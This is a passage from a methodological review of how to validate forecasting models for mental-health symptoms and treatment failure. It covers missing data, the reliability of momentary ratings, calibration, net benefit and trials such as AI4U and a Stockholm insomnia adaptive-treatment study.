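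By a rough calculation, if the models were right for 74.6% of patients with real outcomes, they would need to be right for about 98% of those with imputed outcomes to average 78.1%. That is conceivable, because the models' predictions and the imputed outcomes are both forecasts from the same data. For the random forest, which rose from 76.0% to 80.7%, the same calculation gives more than 100%, so something else must have contributed. Balanced accuracy isn't a simple average over patients, and the models with imputed outcomes were also trained on more patients.

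The imputation may have caused a second problem, because it used the outcome to fill in missing inputs. If it did so for test patients, some of their week-four data contained information from week 12.

The paper defends this choice by citing earlier methodological research, which recommends including the outcome in imputation and finds that doing so gives more robust estimates than removing cases, without creating circular results. It also reports that accuracy in the more cautious analysis still exceeds its 67% threshold for clinical usefulness in every patient group, with averages from 68.1% for panic disorder to 70.2% for social anxiety. It acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the 3.5-point difference is bias and how much is a real benefit of imputation.

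Imputing outcomes is easier to defend for training than for testing. It can help a model learn how symptoms relate to results, because it keeps patients in the training data who would otherwise be dropped. But measuring accuracy requires observed outcomes, so the 74.6% figure is the better estimate of the accuracy a clinic would see, at least among patients who complete the final questionnaire.

### A procedure for comparing methods with incomplete data

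Analysts should first count the people and days lost at each step, from everyone who started to those in the final test, and compare the pre-treatment scores of the people excluded and included. If many participants have almost no data, analysts should repeat the analysis without them. *Comorbid anxiety predicts lower odds of MDD improvement in a trial* (2024) used data from a smartphone trial in which 41% of participants had provided only demographic facts and a first depression score. When the researchers reran their models without this group, only one model predicted improvement significantly better than chance.

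Researchers should score every method on the same patients and prompts, using the preset fallback forecast wherever a model can't produce its own. They should also leave missed prompts as missing. *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* (2026) predicts students' next answers and does not substitute a later answer when the next prompt is missed. Substituting would turn a forecast for a few hours ahead into one for the next day, which would reduce the accuracy of the last-value baseline more than that of the mean baseline.

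Researchers can check whether the ranking of methods holds under different assumptions about the missing answers. The first analysis uses only the observed outcomes. The second weights each observed outcome by the inverse of its estimated chance of being observed. If patients who are doing badly at week four return the final questionnaire 60% of the time and others 90%, each observed patient counts 1/0.6 = 1.67 times in the first group and 1/0.9 = 1.11 times in the second. *Beyond Anxiety and Avoidance* estimates such weights from the training days alone and notes that they do not correct for answers missing not at random. To examine that possibility, researchers can impute the missing outcomes, make them worse by one point, then two, and so on, and report the shift at which another method ranks first. If that happens only at an implausibly large shift, the missing data are unlikely to have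 decided the comparison.

Finally, a validation report should state how much data a patient must provide before the service uses the model, and what it uses until then. In *A machine learning-based ecological momentary intervention for mental health promotion in youth*, Rauschenberg, Schirmbeck and colleagues (2026) retrained each participant's network overnight only if the participant had given at least 20 answers in total and averaged at least 1.5 a day, about a quarter of the prompts. Nine of the 58 people who started provided too little data for the algorithm and never entered the randomized comparison. Rauschenberg and colleagues call the limits pragmatic and say they still need testing.

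A service can set its own minimum number of answers for using the model. With the tuning data, it can plot the error of the model and of partial pooling against the number of answers, then switch to the model at the point where the model's error becomes lower. The test should then cover the whole system, including patients who only ever get the baseline. If a model removed 10% of the baseline's error for 49 of 58 patients and the other nine got the baseline, the error across all 58 would fall by about 8.4%, assuming the baseline is equally accurate for both groups.

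## Allowing for noise in patients' answers

Even a patient who answers every prompt might rate their happiness at 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, then at 70 when asked again within a minute. This measurement noise limits how accurate any forecast can look, and it affects some baselines more than others.

### Reliability within one patient

Each answer is the patient's true state plus noise. Reliability is the share of the variance in one patient's answers that comes from real changes in that state:

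reliability = variance of true state / (variance of true state + variance of noise)

A questionnaire can distinguish between patients more reliably than it measures changes within one patient. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students*, which covered 782 students in Spain, reported a reliability of 0.99 for differences between students. For changes within a student, reliability was only 0.48 for positive feelings and 0.59 for negative ones. Averaging dozens of answers removes most of the noise from a student's mean, but a forecast is tested against a single answer.

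Some published figures mix the two kinds of reliability. Rohde, Homan and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood*, report an alpha (a measure of how closely items agree) of 0.88 for 11 mood items. They pooled the answers of 93 students, and they acknowledge that this does not separate differences between students from changes within each student.

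Reliability also varies from patient to patient. If the noise variance is 0.4, answers from a patient whose true state has a variance of 0.6 have a reliability of 0.6, while answers from a steadier patient with a true variance of 0.1 have a reliability of 0.2.

### Three ways to estimate reliability

The most direct way to estimate the noise in patients' answers is to ask the same question twice in one survey. Half the average squared difference between the two answers estimates the noise variance, because both answers contain noise. If four pairs of answers differ by 10, 0, −10 and 20 points, the average squared difference is 150, so the estimated noise variance is 75 and the standard deviation is about 9 points.

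Dejonckheere, Demeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the reliability of single-item momentary affective measurements in experience sampling*, found that noise made up about 27% of the variance in ratings, which implies a reliability of 0.73. m-Path's *How do you assess the reliability of single-item ratings in ESM*, a blog post by Dejonckheere, describes the design. For a week, 91 people rated 12 emotions ten times a day, and each survey asked about one randomly chosen emotion twice. The typical error was about 8 points out of 100, and smaller near the ends of the scale. Leertouwer and Schuurman (2025) point out in *Reliability for single item measures* that the method can overestimate reliability if people remember their first answer and repeat it.

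A second method measures how closely the answers to several items about similar feelings rise and fall together. It counts disagreement between items as noise, although the person's feelings may really differ. *Improving the comparability of momentary affect assessments and accounting for item-specific effects* (Koch, Jähne and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who is stressed but not sad at one prompt and sad but not stressed at the next. The average of the two items stays the same while both feelings change.

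Estimates from this method depend heavily on the formula. *Assessing the internal consistency reliability of ecological momentary assessment measures* (2025) used ratings that university students in the Netherlands gave up to four times a day for 85 days. In the supplementary material, Castro-Alvarez, Zhou and colleagues report reliability estimates from 0.31 to 0.75 for the same negative-feelings scale in the Dutch-speaking group, though some formulas used only students with at least 100 answers. Validation reports should therefore name the formula and show whether their conclusions hold for a range of reliability values.

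The third method fits a dynamic linear model, which treats whatever carries over to the next answer as real and the rest as noise. Schuurman, Houtveen and Hamaker (2015), in *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling*, fitted one to about three months of daily mood ratings from each of eight women. They report that noise made up 34% to 50% of the variance, but the variances in their table imply a wider range, about 30% to 75%. The three highest shares belong to women whose carry-over was not clearly different from zero, and without carry-over the model cannot separate noise from real change.

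Short series make this separation difficult. In simulations by Schuurman and colleagues, maximum likelihood estimated one of the model's two variances as zero in almost 30% of series with 200 answers and almost 13% of those with 500. Analysts who got such a result could wrongly conclude that the answers contained no noise. Bayesian estimation worked better for short series.

The model also counts a real change as noise if it disappears before the next prompt. Leertouwer and Schuurman therefore regard its estimate as a lower bound on reliability. The distinction between brief changes and answering errors hardly matters for forecasts based only on past answers, because past answers cannot predict such a change any better than they can predict a slip of the finger.

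| Item | Source | Reliability within a person |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions, repeated in one survey | Dejonckheere and colleagues | About 0.73 |
| Daily mood | Schuurman and colleagues | 0.50 to 0.66 as reported |
| Cheerful | Castro-Alvarez and colleagues | 0.80 |
| Stressed | Castro-Alvarez and colleagues | 0.65 to 0.69 |
| Sad | Castro-Alvarez and colleagues | 0.50 to 0.57 |
| Tired | Castro-Alvarez and colleagues | 0.31 to 0.38 |

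The last four rows give medians for students who answered in English and in Dutch, from a model that combines the second and third methods. The low figure for "tired" may mean only that tiredness often changes separately from other negative feelings.

### The lowest error any forecast can reach

Suppose a patient's answers have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.6. The true state then has a variance of 0.6 and the noise a variance of 0.4. If the true state's carry-over from one prompt to the next is 0.8, successive answers correlate at only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

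The earlier formulas give a squared error of 1.00 for the personal mean, 2(1 − 0.48) = 1.04 for the last value and 1 − 0.48² = 0.77 for AR(1). A Kalman filter with the right parameters predicts the next true state with a squared error of 0.33, and the next answer with a squared error of 0.73 because the answer also contains noise.

Even a forecaster who knew the current true state exactly could not predict the new random change, which has a variance of 0.6 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.22, or the noise in the next answer, which has a variance of 0.4. The forecaster's average squared error would therefore be 0.62.

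| Forecast | Squared error, next answer | R² | Squared error, next true state | Share of the mean's true-state error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal mean | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Last value | 1.04 | −0.04 | 0.64 | −7% |
| AR(1) | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 38% |
| Kalman filter | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 45% |
| Current true state known | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 64% |

Noise in patients' answers adds the same 0.4 to the expected squared error of every forecast, which makes the percentage differences between methods smaller. The Kalman filter's squared error is 5% below AR(1)'s when measured against the answers, but 10% below when measured against the true state. The ranking of the methods is the same in both columns, so noise is not a valid excuse for a model that loses to a baseline.

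Noise changes which baseline is strongest. Predicting the last value is much more accurate than predicting the mean when successive answers correlate at 0.8, but slightly less accurate in this example.

The best attainable R² here is about 0.38, so a paper that reported 0.6 for such a patient would probably have a data leak. Two other causes are worth checking first. A model that knows about tomorrow's exam can predict part of the coming change in mood, although noise still limits its R² to 0.6. Pooling patients whose averages differ also raises the limit, in this example from 0.38 to 1 − 0.62/2 = 0.69 if the between-patient variance is 1.

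In the bipolar study by Busk and colleagues, the hierarchical model's squared error for existing patients was 38% lower than the error from predicting each patient's personal mean. How close that is to the largest possible reduction depends on how reliable and persistent those patients' mood ratings were.

A rough calculation suggests that noise explains only part of the error in the benchmark by Fechtelpeter and colleagues. An error of 8 points out of 100 corresponds to about 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 7. If the benchmark's items were equally noisy, even a perfect forecast of the true state would have an MAE of about 0.4. The recurrent network's MAE was about 0.8, so much of its error probably came from real changes it failed to predict.

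### What noise in the inputs does to a model

Noise in earlier answers weakens the estimated carry-over. An autoregression on the example patient's answers would estimate it as 0.48, not 0.8. For one of the eight women in the study by Schuurman and colleagues, the estimate rose from 0.21 to 0.69 when the model allowed for noise, though the 95% interval around 0.69 ran from 0.07 to 0.97.

The weakened coefficient is still the right one for forecasting from a raw answer. Multiplying the latest answer's distance from the mean by 0.8 instead would raise the squared error from 0.77 to 0.87, because the forecast would include too much of the noise. This larger coefficient should be used in a Kalman filter, which first reduces the noise in the current estimate.

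Noise does more harm to AR(1) forecasts for later prompts. A coefficient of 0.48 implies that answers two prompts apart correlate at 0.48² = 0.23, but with a reliability of 0.6 and a carry-over of 0.8, their real correlation is 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.38. Estimating a separate correlation for each horizon avoids this mistake. The correlations at one and two prompts also give a quick estimate of the noise. Dividing 0.38 by 0.48 gives the carry-over, about 0.8, and dividing 0.48 by 0.8 gives the reliability, 0.6. One patient usually provides too few answers for this estimate, but averaging the correlations over many training patients makes it more stable.

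When a model includes several items, noise in one can make another appear to have an effect that it does not have. Suppose a noise-free stress rating, also with a variance of 1, correlates at −0.5 with the example patient's true mood but has no separate influence on later mood. A regression on the noisy mood answer and the stress rating would give stress a coefficient of about −0.15, because the stress rating provides information about true mood that the noisy answer lacks. Including stress improves the forecast, but an app that targeted stress because of this coefficient would be acting on a false effect.

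### Why smoothing the test answers makes forecasts look better

Smoothing the answers used to test a model reduces noise, but it also gives the model part of the value it has to forecast. If researchers replace each of the example patient's answers with the average of that answer and the one before, half of the next smoothed value comes from an answer the model already has.

An AR(1) forecast of the next raw answer has a squared error of 0.77. The same forecast's error is half as large for the smoothed value, so its squared error is 0.77/4 = 0.19. The variance of the smoothed values is 0.74, so R² rises from 0.23 to 0.74, almost twice the limit of 0.38, without any improvement in the forecast. Repeating the last smoothed value would give an R² of 0.58, although repeating the last raw answer predicts the next one worse than the mean does.

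A service can legitimately forecast an average of future answers, such as the next seven, if its decisions require it. In the example, that average has a reliability of 0.87, but it is still harder to predict than the next answer because most of the seven answers lie further ahead. The Kalman filter's R² is 0.19 for the average and 0.27 for the next answer.

### How a narrow range of scores hides severe episodes

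A forecast can have a small average error because patients are usually well. In the bipolar data, about 90% of mood scores were near neutral, 8.7% indicated depression and 1.7% indicated mania. Always predicting the population mean gave an RMSE of less than 8% of the range from −3 to 3, although this forecast never predicts an episode. Busk and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assess how well their method anticipates severe cases.

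In an invented example, a patient's mood is 0 on 90 of 100 days and −2 on the other ten. Always forecasting 0 gives a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.20. A model that correctly predicts −2 on eight of the bad days, but also predicts it on 12 good days, has an MAE of 0.28. The model has a worse MAE, but unlike the constant forecast, it could prompt a clinician to call.

Models with almost equal average errors can reproduce extreme scores at very different rates. Busk and colleagues compared their linear hierarchical model with an ordinal one, which predicts the steps of the scale as ordered categories. The RMSEs were 0.324 and 0.330. In scores simulated from the fitted models, the linear model produced 93% as many depressed scores as the real data contained and 73% as many manic ones. The ordinal model produced 65% and 24%. This check does not show whether the extreme scores fell on the right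 days.

Narrow ranges cause a statistical problem too. Many patients usually give the lowest possible answer to questions about negative feelings. *Skewness and Staging* notes that this floor effect violates assumptions of multilevel autoregressive models.

### Scoring rare deteriorations separately

Calculating the usual error on bad days alone does not solve the problem, because a model that forecast −2 every day would then look perfect. The test has to count false alarms as well:

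1. Define a deterioration before seeing the test results. One definition might be a mood of −1 or lower on two of three days, after at least a week above −1.
2. Count each episode once. If an episode lasts ten days, the last-value forecast is right on the last nine but always misses the start.
3. Set each method's alarm threshold on the tuning data so that all methods give about the same number of alarms, such as one per patient per month.
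4. On the test data, compare the share of episodes that each method predicted, how early it did so and how many false alarms it gave.
5. Report the number of episodes and a confidence interval. Predicting eight of ten episodes gives a 95% interval from 44% to 97%.

The latest answer and each patient's past rate of episodes are useful baselines. The definition of an episode requires two low answers because a single extreme answer is often partly noise. With a reliability of 0.6, an answer 2 points below a patient's average suggests a true state only 1.2 points below that average. With a carry-over of 0.8, the next answer will be about 1 point below average, whether or not the app does anything.

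In *Daily estimates of clinical severity of symptoms in bipolar disorder*, Busk, Faurholt-Jepsen and colleagues (2020) used patients' daily self-assessments from the same trial to estimate a clinician's ratings of depression and mania. They scored severe states separately, and their model also gave the probability that a rating was at least 13, the cut-off for an episode.

| Clinician's rating | Ratings of 13 or more | R² of model | AUC of personal mean | AUC of model |
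|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 20.4% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Mania | 5.0% | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.84 |

The mania model ranked high ratings above low ones fairly well, despite a very low R². The evidence is thin, since 5% of 280 ratings is only 14. The results also do not show that the model could warn of an episode in advance, because it estimated the patient's current state and the team held out ratings at random.

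### Choosing between the patient's rating and the clinician's

Patients' mood ratings in this trial correlated at −0.40 with the clinician's depression scores and at 0.22 with the mania scores. Noise weakens such correlations. If the patients' ratings had a reliability of 0.6 and the clinician's 0.8, the strongest possible correlation would be √(0.6 × 0.8), or 0.69. Both observed correlations are much weaker than that, so the patients' and clinician's ratings probably measure partly different things.

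Neither the patient's own ratings nor the clinician's score is automatically the correct target. Patients may lose insight into their illness during an episode, and clinicians can misjudge symptoms. A clinician's score also covers several days and many symptoms, such as sleep, while a phone item may cover only current mood. *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment* gives an example from pain research, where momentary ratings may suit studies of bodily processes better, but people's overall memory of pain better predicts some of their later behaviour.

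A model's target should match the decision it will guide. An app that offers a breathing exercise when someone feels tense can use the person's own rating as the target. A service that calls patients to prevent relapse needs to test its model against clinical ratings or actual relapses. Good forecasts of the answers patients enter on their phones are only indirect evidence that the model can predict either.

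The baselines depend on what the model predicts. If it predicts a clinician's score, they should include the patient's previous clinical score and a regression on self-rated mood. In the trial, the hierarchical model's RMSE for depression was 3.85 points with all self-assessment items and 4.05 with mood alone, compared with about 4.3 when the patient's average clinical score was used as the prediction. The other items therefore reduced the error by less than mood did.

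### When patients start using the scale differently

Changes in a patient's answers may not match changes in their mood. *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment* describes a laboratory experiment in which some groups received more painful pressure than others, but their average pain ratings did not differ. People apparently rated each stimulus relative to the others they had felt. If mood ratings work the same way, a patient who recovers may start comparing each day with better days and give the same answers as before.

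Patients may also learn what a question means. In a small study that the same review describes, only 68% of people with minimal training said they had followed the instruction to rate the moment before the call, compared with 98% with more training.

This kind of drift, like a slow change in symptoms, makes the long-run personal mean too easy to beat. If a patient's ratings fall steadily by one point over 60 days only because the patient uses the scale differently, the mean of all past answers ends up half a point too high. The mean of the last seven days is only 0.07 points too high, so it is again the fairer baseline.

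A service cannot tell from forecast errors alone whether patients' moods have changed or their use of the rating scale has drifted. It can check by comparing phone answers with a clinical interview at the start and again after a few months. If patients with the same clinical score now give lower mood ratings, their use of the scale has probably changed. Repeating one item within each survey in the first and last weeks would also show whether answers have become noisier.

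Some of the noise may come from patients who stop reading the questions. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* flagged surveys as careless if students spent a second or less per item or gave the same answer to every item. Only 0.86% of surveys met either condition, and eight students submitted half of those. Researchers should set such a rule before testing and remove the same surveys for every method, because identical answers can be genuine and the last-value forecast predicts them especially easily.

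## Testing whether better forecasts lead to better treatment choices

Suppose a clinic can give extra support to only one of two patients in online therapy for depression. With ordinary support, patient A would finish with a MADRS-S score of 24 and patient B with 16. Extra support would lower A's final score to 23 and B's to 9. A perfect forecast of the scores under ordinary support would rank A as in greater need, but extra support would lower B's score by 7 points and A's by only 1.

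### Why an accurate forecast can mislead about treatment

A treatment's effect on a patient is the difference between that patient's outcomes with and without it, which is 1 point for A and 7 points for B. A clinic sees only one of the two outcomes for each patient, so even held-out data do not contain this difference.

Estimates of the average effect based on records of past care can also be wrong. In this invented clinic, therapists mostly phoned patients who were doing badly. The calls lowered the failure rate by 10 percentage points, whether patients were doing badly or well.

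| Patients | Phoned | Failures | Not phoned | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing badly | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Doing well | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 42 (42%) | 100 | 28 (28%) |

A model whose only input is who received a call would estimate that calls raise the failure rate by 14 points. Adding a measure of how patients were doing corrects the estimate only if the clinic recorded whatever the therapists were reacting to.

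Even correct risk forecasts depend on past care. Of the 100 patients who were doing badly, 52 failed, so a forecast of 52% is accurate as long as the clinic phones these patients. If it stopped phoning them, 60% would fail.

Randomizing the treatment solves the problem, because the choice then does not depend on the patient's condition. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) recommends that researchers who want to improve treatment decisions model the outcome under each option, or the treatment effect itself.

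A less demanding check is whether a forecast is specific to one treatment. *Machine Learning Model for Response to Internet-Delivered CBT vs Antidepressant Medication* (2025) trained a model on people starting ICBT to predict how their depression would change over four weeks, then tested it on other ICBT patients and on people starting antidepressants. A model that predicts equally well in both groups probably identifies people who would improve with either treatment, so it can't help choose between treatments. A difference in accuracy would be harder to interpret, because the study recruited the two groups separately and they may differ in other ways.

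### Calibration

A clinic that acts on predicted risks needs those risks to match actual failure rates. A model is calibrated if, among all patients to whom it gives a risk of 30%, about 30% fail, and likewise for every other risk it gives. In symbols, with f(X) for the predicted risk and Y = 1 for a failure:

E[Y | f(X) = α] = α

Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If treatment fails for 40% of patients, a model that gives every patient a 40% risk of failure is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them.

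The expected calibration error is one summary measure. Analysts sort patients into bins by predicted risk, take the gap between the average prediction and the actual failure rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of patients. Suppose one bin has 60 patients, with an average predicted risk of 20% and an actual failure rate of 25%, and the other has 40 patients, with an average predicted risk of 70% and an actual failure rate of 60%. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

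Coutts and colleagues consider calibration good when the error is 0.1 or less. Their model of remission in established schizophrenia had an error of 0.16 in the trial it came from and 0.23 in first-episode patients, for whom it overestimated the risk of not reaching remission. The overestimate is unsurprising, because about 70% of the patients with established illness were not in remission after three months, compared with 32% of the first-episode patients.

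### Net benefit

Net benefit measures how useful a model's alarms are at a chosen risk threshold, t. The clinic adapts treatment for patients whose predicted risk is above t and leaves the others alone. At a risk of exactly t, the clinic considers the two choices equally good, so t times the benefit of a correct alarm must equal 1 − t times the cost of a false one. A false alarm therefore costs t/(1 − t) times as much as a correct alarm is worth:

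net benefit = (correct alarms / patients) − (false alarms / patients) × t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 0.3 means that adapting treatment for ten patients is only just worthwhile if treatment would otherwise fail for three of them. Each false alarm therefore counts 3/7 (about 0.43) as much as a correct alarm.

In a hypothetical clinic, standard treatment would fail for 400 of 1,000 patients. A regression model has a sensitivity of 79% (the share of failures it flags) and a specificity of 76.6% (the share of successes it does not flag). A complex model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 76%. Their balanced accuracies, 77.8% and 78.0%, are close to those of regression and machine learning in the Stockholm data.

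| Rule | Correct alarms | False alarms | Net benefit at t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt for nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adapt for everybody | 400 | 600 | 0.143 |
| Regression | 316 | 140 | 0.256 |
| Complex model | 320 | 144 | 0.258 |

Using either model is much better than adapting treatment for everybody. The complex model improves on the regression by the equivalent of only about 2.5 extra correct alarms per 1,000 patients, and the cost of collecting more data or maintaining the model could easily outweigh that gain.

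Net benefit counts every correct alarm equally, although patients A and B would gain very different amounts from extra support. It can show which model identifies future failures without too many false alarms, but not whether the extra support prevents those failures.

### Decision curves for two psychosis models

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, because clinicians may disagree about the right one. Coutts and colleagues drew curves for their two remission models, with non-remission as the outcome to detect. A clinician might respond to a high risk of non-remission by starting clozapine, a drug for treatment-resistant psychosis, earlier than usual.

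The model for established schizophrenia was better than treating everybody or nobody when the threshold for treatment was a 50% to 90% risk of non-remission. A psychiatrist willing to treat at a 30% risk would gain nothing from it, because so many of these patients do not reach remission that treating everybody is at least as good. The first-episode model was useful only at thresholds between 30% and 40%.

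Neither curve includes a simple model, such as a regression on the pre-treatment symptom score. Coutts and colleagues argue that initial severity doesn't explain their results, because the established-schizophrenia model had higher balanced accuracy among patients of middling severity (60% to 62%) than among the mildest and most severe quarters (50% to 57%). But a rule based only on severity could produce the same pattern. It would make the same prediction for nearly everyone in an extreme group, giving a balanced accuracy of about 50%, and would separate patients only near its cut-off. Adding the regression's curve to the plot would test their argument more directly.

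### The AI4U trial: letting a network choose exercises

In the AI4U trial, published in September 2026, Rauschenberg and colleagues tested whether forecasts can improve treatment choices. They used the same general type of recurrent network that had the lowest error in the forecasting benchmark. Participants were aged 14 to 25 and came from the general population and counselling services in Germany.

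After ten days of questionnaires, each participant spent 30 days doing short exercises on a phone. The trial was micro-randomized, meaning that it randomized the same people repeatedly. Up to seven times a day, the app used a virtual coin toss to decide whether the next exercise would be chosen by the network or at random.

When it was the network's turn, the choice had three steps:

1. The network started from the participant's latest answers to 15 items and simulated the next six questionnaires, about a day's worth, once for each exercise.
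2. It averaged the simulated answers over all items and questionnaires, after reversing negative items, to give each exercise a score.
3. It drew an exercise at random, with better scores giving a higher chance.

The last step used the softmax function, which makes each exercise's chance of selection proportional to e raised to the power of its score. The scores appear to be in points on the seven-point answer scale. If so, an exercise that scored 0.2 points above seven equally scored alternatives had a 15% chance of selection, compared with 12.5% under random choice. A lead of a full point would raise its chance only to 28%. Unless the predicted differences were large, the two methods may have delivered a similar mix of exercises, which would make a benefit hard to detect.

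The team planned for 60 participants, which would have given an 87% chance of detecting a small effect. The randomized phase had 49, and the analysis covered 42 because a server restart damaged six participants' records and one participant gave too few answers. The analysis compared answers at the next questionnaire, typically about two and a half hours after the exercise.

| Outcome at the next questionnaire | Network minus random choice | 95% interval | p-value |
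|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary resilience | 0.147 | 0.004 to 0.290 | 0.044 |
| Positive feelings | 0.012 | −0.11 to 0.14 | 0.839 |
| Negative feelings | 0.093 | −0.02 to 0.21 | 0.103 |

Momentary resilience is measured by a single item, "I can handle all the difficulties that I may encounter", rated from 1 to 7. The gain of 0.147 points is equivalent to about one participant in seven answering one point higher. There was no evidence of benefit for positive or negative feelings, and the estimate for negative feelings was a slight increase.

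The resilience result is weak evidence because the team tested three outcomes. A Bonferroni correction raises its p-value from 0.044 to 0.13.

The choice of outcomes also makes the result harder to interpret. The network was designed to improve the average of 15 items over a day. Resilience is only one of those items, while the measures of positive and negative feelings cover six. If the network worked as intended, those measures should have improved too, though perhaps only after the next questionnaire. A trial with the 15-item average over the following day as its main outcome would test whether the network improves what it was designed to improve.

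The trial excluded people with a current mental disorder, people using mental-health services and people at acute risk of suicide. Although 36% of participants reported moderate or severe distress at the start, Rauschenberg and colleagues say their results should not count as evidence for psychiatric treatment or crisis care. Patients in treatment might have more room to improve, but they might also respond differently to the exercises.

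Participants' self-reported resilience rose by about half a standard deviation over the 40 days. Everyone received exercises from both methods, and no group went without the app, so the change could have come from the exercises, the daily questions or the passage of time. Of the 49 participants, 48 completed the final assessment, and the team recorded no serious adverse events.

### The comparators that AI4U lacked

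Rauschenberg and colleagues distinguish forecasting performance from policy value, which is how much better people do when a given method chooses their exercises. A network could forecast well and still lead to poor choices if its errors concern the effects of exercises. It could also lead to good choices without matching exercises to people, by recommending exercises that help almost everyone. Rauschenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

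Suppose one of eight exercises raises everyone's resilience by 0.4 points and the other seven do nothing. Choosing at random produces an average gain of 0.4/8 = 0.05 points. A method that picks the helpful exercise half the time produces 0.20, which beats random choice by 0.15, about as much as the network did. Always giving the helpful exercise would produce 0.40 without any forecasts.

A future trial should therefore also compare the network with two simpler methods. One is to give everyone the exercise that worked best on average in earlier data. The other is a simple rule, such as a breathing exercise when stress is 5 or higher and a journal of joyful moments otherwise. The difference in outcomes between the network and the better of these methods is the benefit of the network's more complicated choices. That difference is probably smaller than the difference between the network and random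 choice, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as much data.

The team could get a rough answer from the existing data. When the app chose at random, every exercise had the same chance of being chosen, so participants' answers after each one give a fair estimate of its average effect. The team could identify the best exercise in half of the participants and measure its effect in the other half. The estimate would be imprecise, since each exercise accounts for only about an eighth of the random choices. It would also miss any loss of effect when people repeat one exercise several times a day.

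### An adaptive strategy for insomnia

The strongest evidence that acting on predictions can help ICBT patients comes from *Proof of Concept for an Adaptive Treatment Strategy to Prevent Failures* (2019), a Stockholm trial of a nine-week online course for insomnia. In week four, therapists applied a handmade rule to 251 patients and classified 102 as at risk of failure. The researchers then randomized these 102, 51 to adapted treatment and 51 to the standard course.

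The rule was a spreadsheet of cut-offs that the researchers had based on three older trials and their own clinical judgement. It combined patients' questionnaire scores with therapists' ratings of factors such as homework and motivation.

Adapted treatment began with a telephone interview of about 30 minutes to find out why the patient was struggling. Therapists could then add phone calls, printed materials or more reminders, but not content about other problems. Treatment counted as failed if the patient's score on the 28-point insomnia scale had neither fallen by at least 8 points nor dropped below 8.

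Standard treatment failed for 32 of 50 at-risk patients (64%). The trial's odds ratio of 0.33 implies that adapted treatment failed for 18 of 49 (37%). The difference is 27 percentage points (95% interval about 8 to 46), so adapting treatment prevented about one failure for every four patients. Adapting treatment took an extra 69 minutes of therapist time per patient, or roughly four hours for each failure prevented. Remission rates in the two at-risk groups did not differ significantly.

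Because patients were randomized, the trial is good evidence that the adaptation helped the patients the rule flagged. It does not show that the rule picked the patients who would benefit most, because only flagged patients could receive the adapted treatment. Extra therapist time might have helped the other patients just as much.

A simpler rule might also have worked. When Forsell and colleagues later fitted regressions to the trial's data, weekly insomnia scores alone explained 38% of the variance in failure, compared with 56% for all 21 of the rule's inputs. The gap would probably be smaller in new patients, because both figures come from the data used for fitting and 66 failures are too few to estimate 21 coefficients reliably. The simpler regression also uses no therapist ratings, which the spreadsheet needed for 165 of the 199 patients in this analysis.

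### What the 67% threshold can support

Forsell and colleagues proposed the insomnia rule's balanced accuracy of 67% (95% interval 61% to 74%) as a preliminary minimum for clinical usefulness. Hentati Isacsson and colleagues applied this minimum to depression, panic disorder and social anxiety, although the insomnia trial had excluded patients with depression.

The trial's rule probably has a higher balanced accuracy than this figure. Forsell and colleagues left out the at-risk patients who had received the adaptation so that it would not affect the result. Their sample therefore contains everyone who was not flagged as at risk but only half of those who were. If the missing half would, without the adaptation, have failed at the same 64% rate as the included half, the rule's sensitivity rises from 48% to 66% and its specificity falls from 86% to 76%. Its balanced accuracy among all 251 patients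 is then about 71%.

The trial also did not establish how accurate a prediction rule must be. It tested only one rule, and a less accurate one might have been good enough if the adaptation was very effective. If the adaptation were ineffective, even perfect predictions would prevent no failures. Forsell and colleagues similarly note that other treatments may be harder to adjust and that the consequences of mistakes differ between patient groups.

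Two models with the same balanced accuracy can also differ in value. A model that correctly identifies 48% of failures and 86% of successes has a balanced accuracy of 67%, and so does a model with those percentages reversed. In the invented clinic with 400 failures per 1,000 patients, the first model has a net benefit of 0.156 at a threshold of 0.3, and the second has 0.210. Adapting treatment for everybody has a net benefit of 0.143, so the first model is barely better than that.

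Adapting treatment for every patient can even be better than following the insomnia rule. Treatment failed for 34 of the 149 patients (23%) whom the rule did not flag. A clinic with enough therapists to justify adapting treatment at a 20% risk of failure would therefore have a higher net benefit if it included those patients too.

A later trial shows that much higher accuracy does not guarantee better outcomes. Hisler, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating a deep-learning client outcome prediction tool as feedback*, randomized 51 therapists in an English ICBT service, who treated 2,394 clients. Half the therapists could see predictions from a recurrent network that had been right about 84% of the time in earlier data, though this is plain accuracy and isn't directly comparable with the 67% figure. These therapists' clients used the online programme more, but their symptoms did not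 improve more overall.

Among clients the network predicted would do badly, those whose therapists saw the predictions were more likely to improve reliably on the depression questionnaire. The trial found no such benefit for anxiety, and the subgroup comparison needs confirmation because it was a secondary analysis. The trial's ISRCTN registration, *A deep learning probability model to deliver feedback-informed, internet-delivered psychotherapy*, lists the platform's maker as the funder, so bias against the tool is unlikely to explain the lack of an overall effect.

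The trials may have had different results because therapists used the predictions differently. In the insomnia trial, therapists had to phone every at-risk patient assigned to adapted treatment and look for changes that might help. In the English trial, therapists learned how to interpret the predictions and discussed example cases during training. The trials also differed in their patients and treatments, so this explanation is a guess.

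A service can use the 67% figure as a reason to run a trial that combines its own model with a definite plan for at-risk patients. The figure does not justify using the model without such a trial, or preferring a complex model to a regression that also exceeds 67%.

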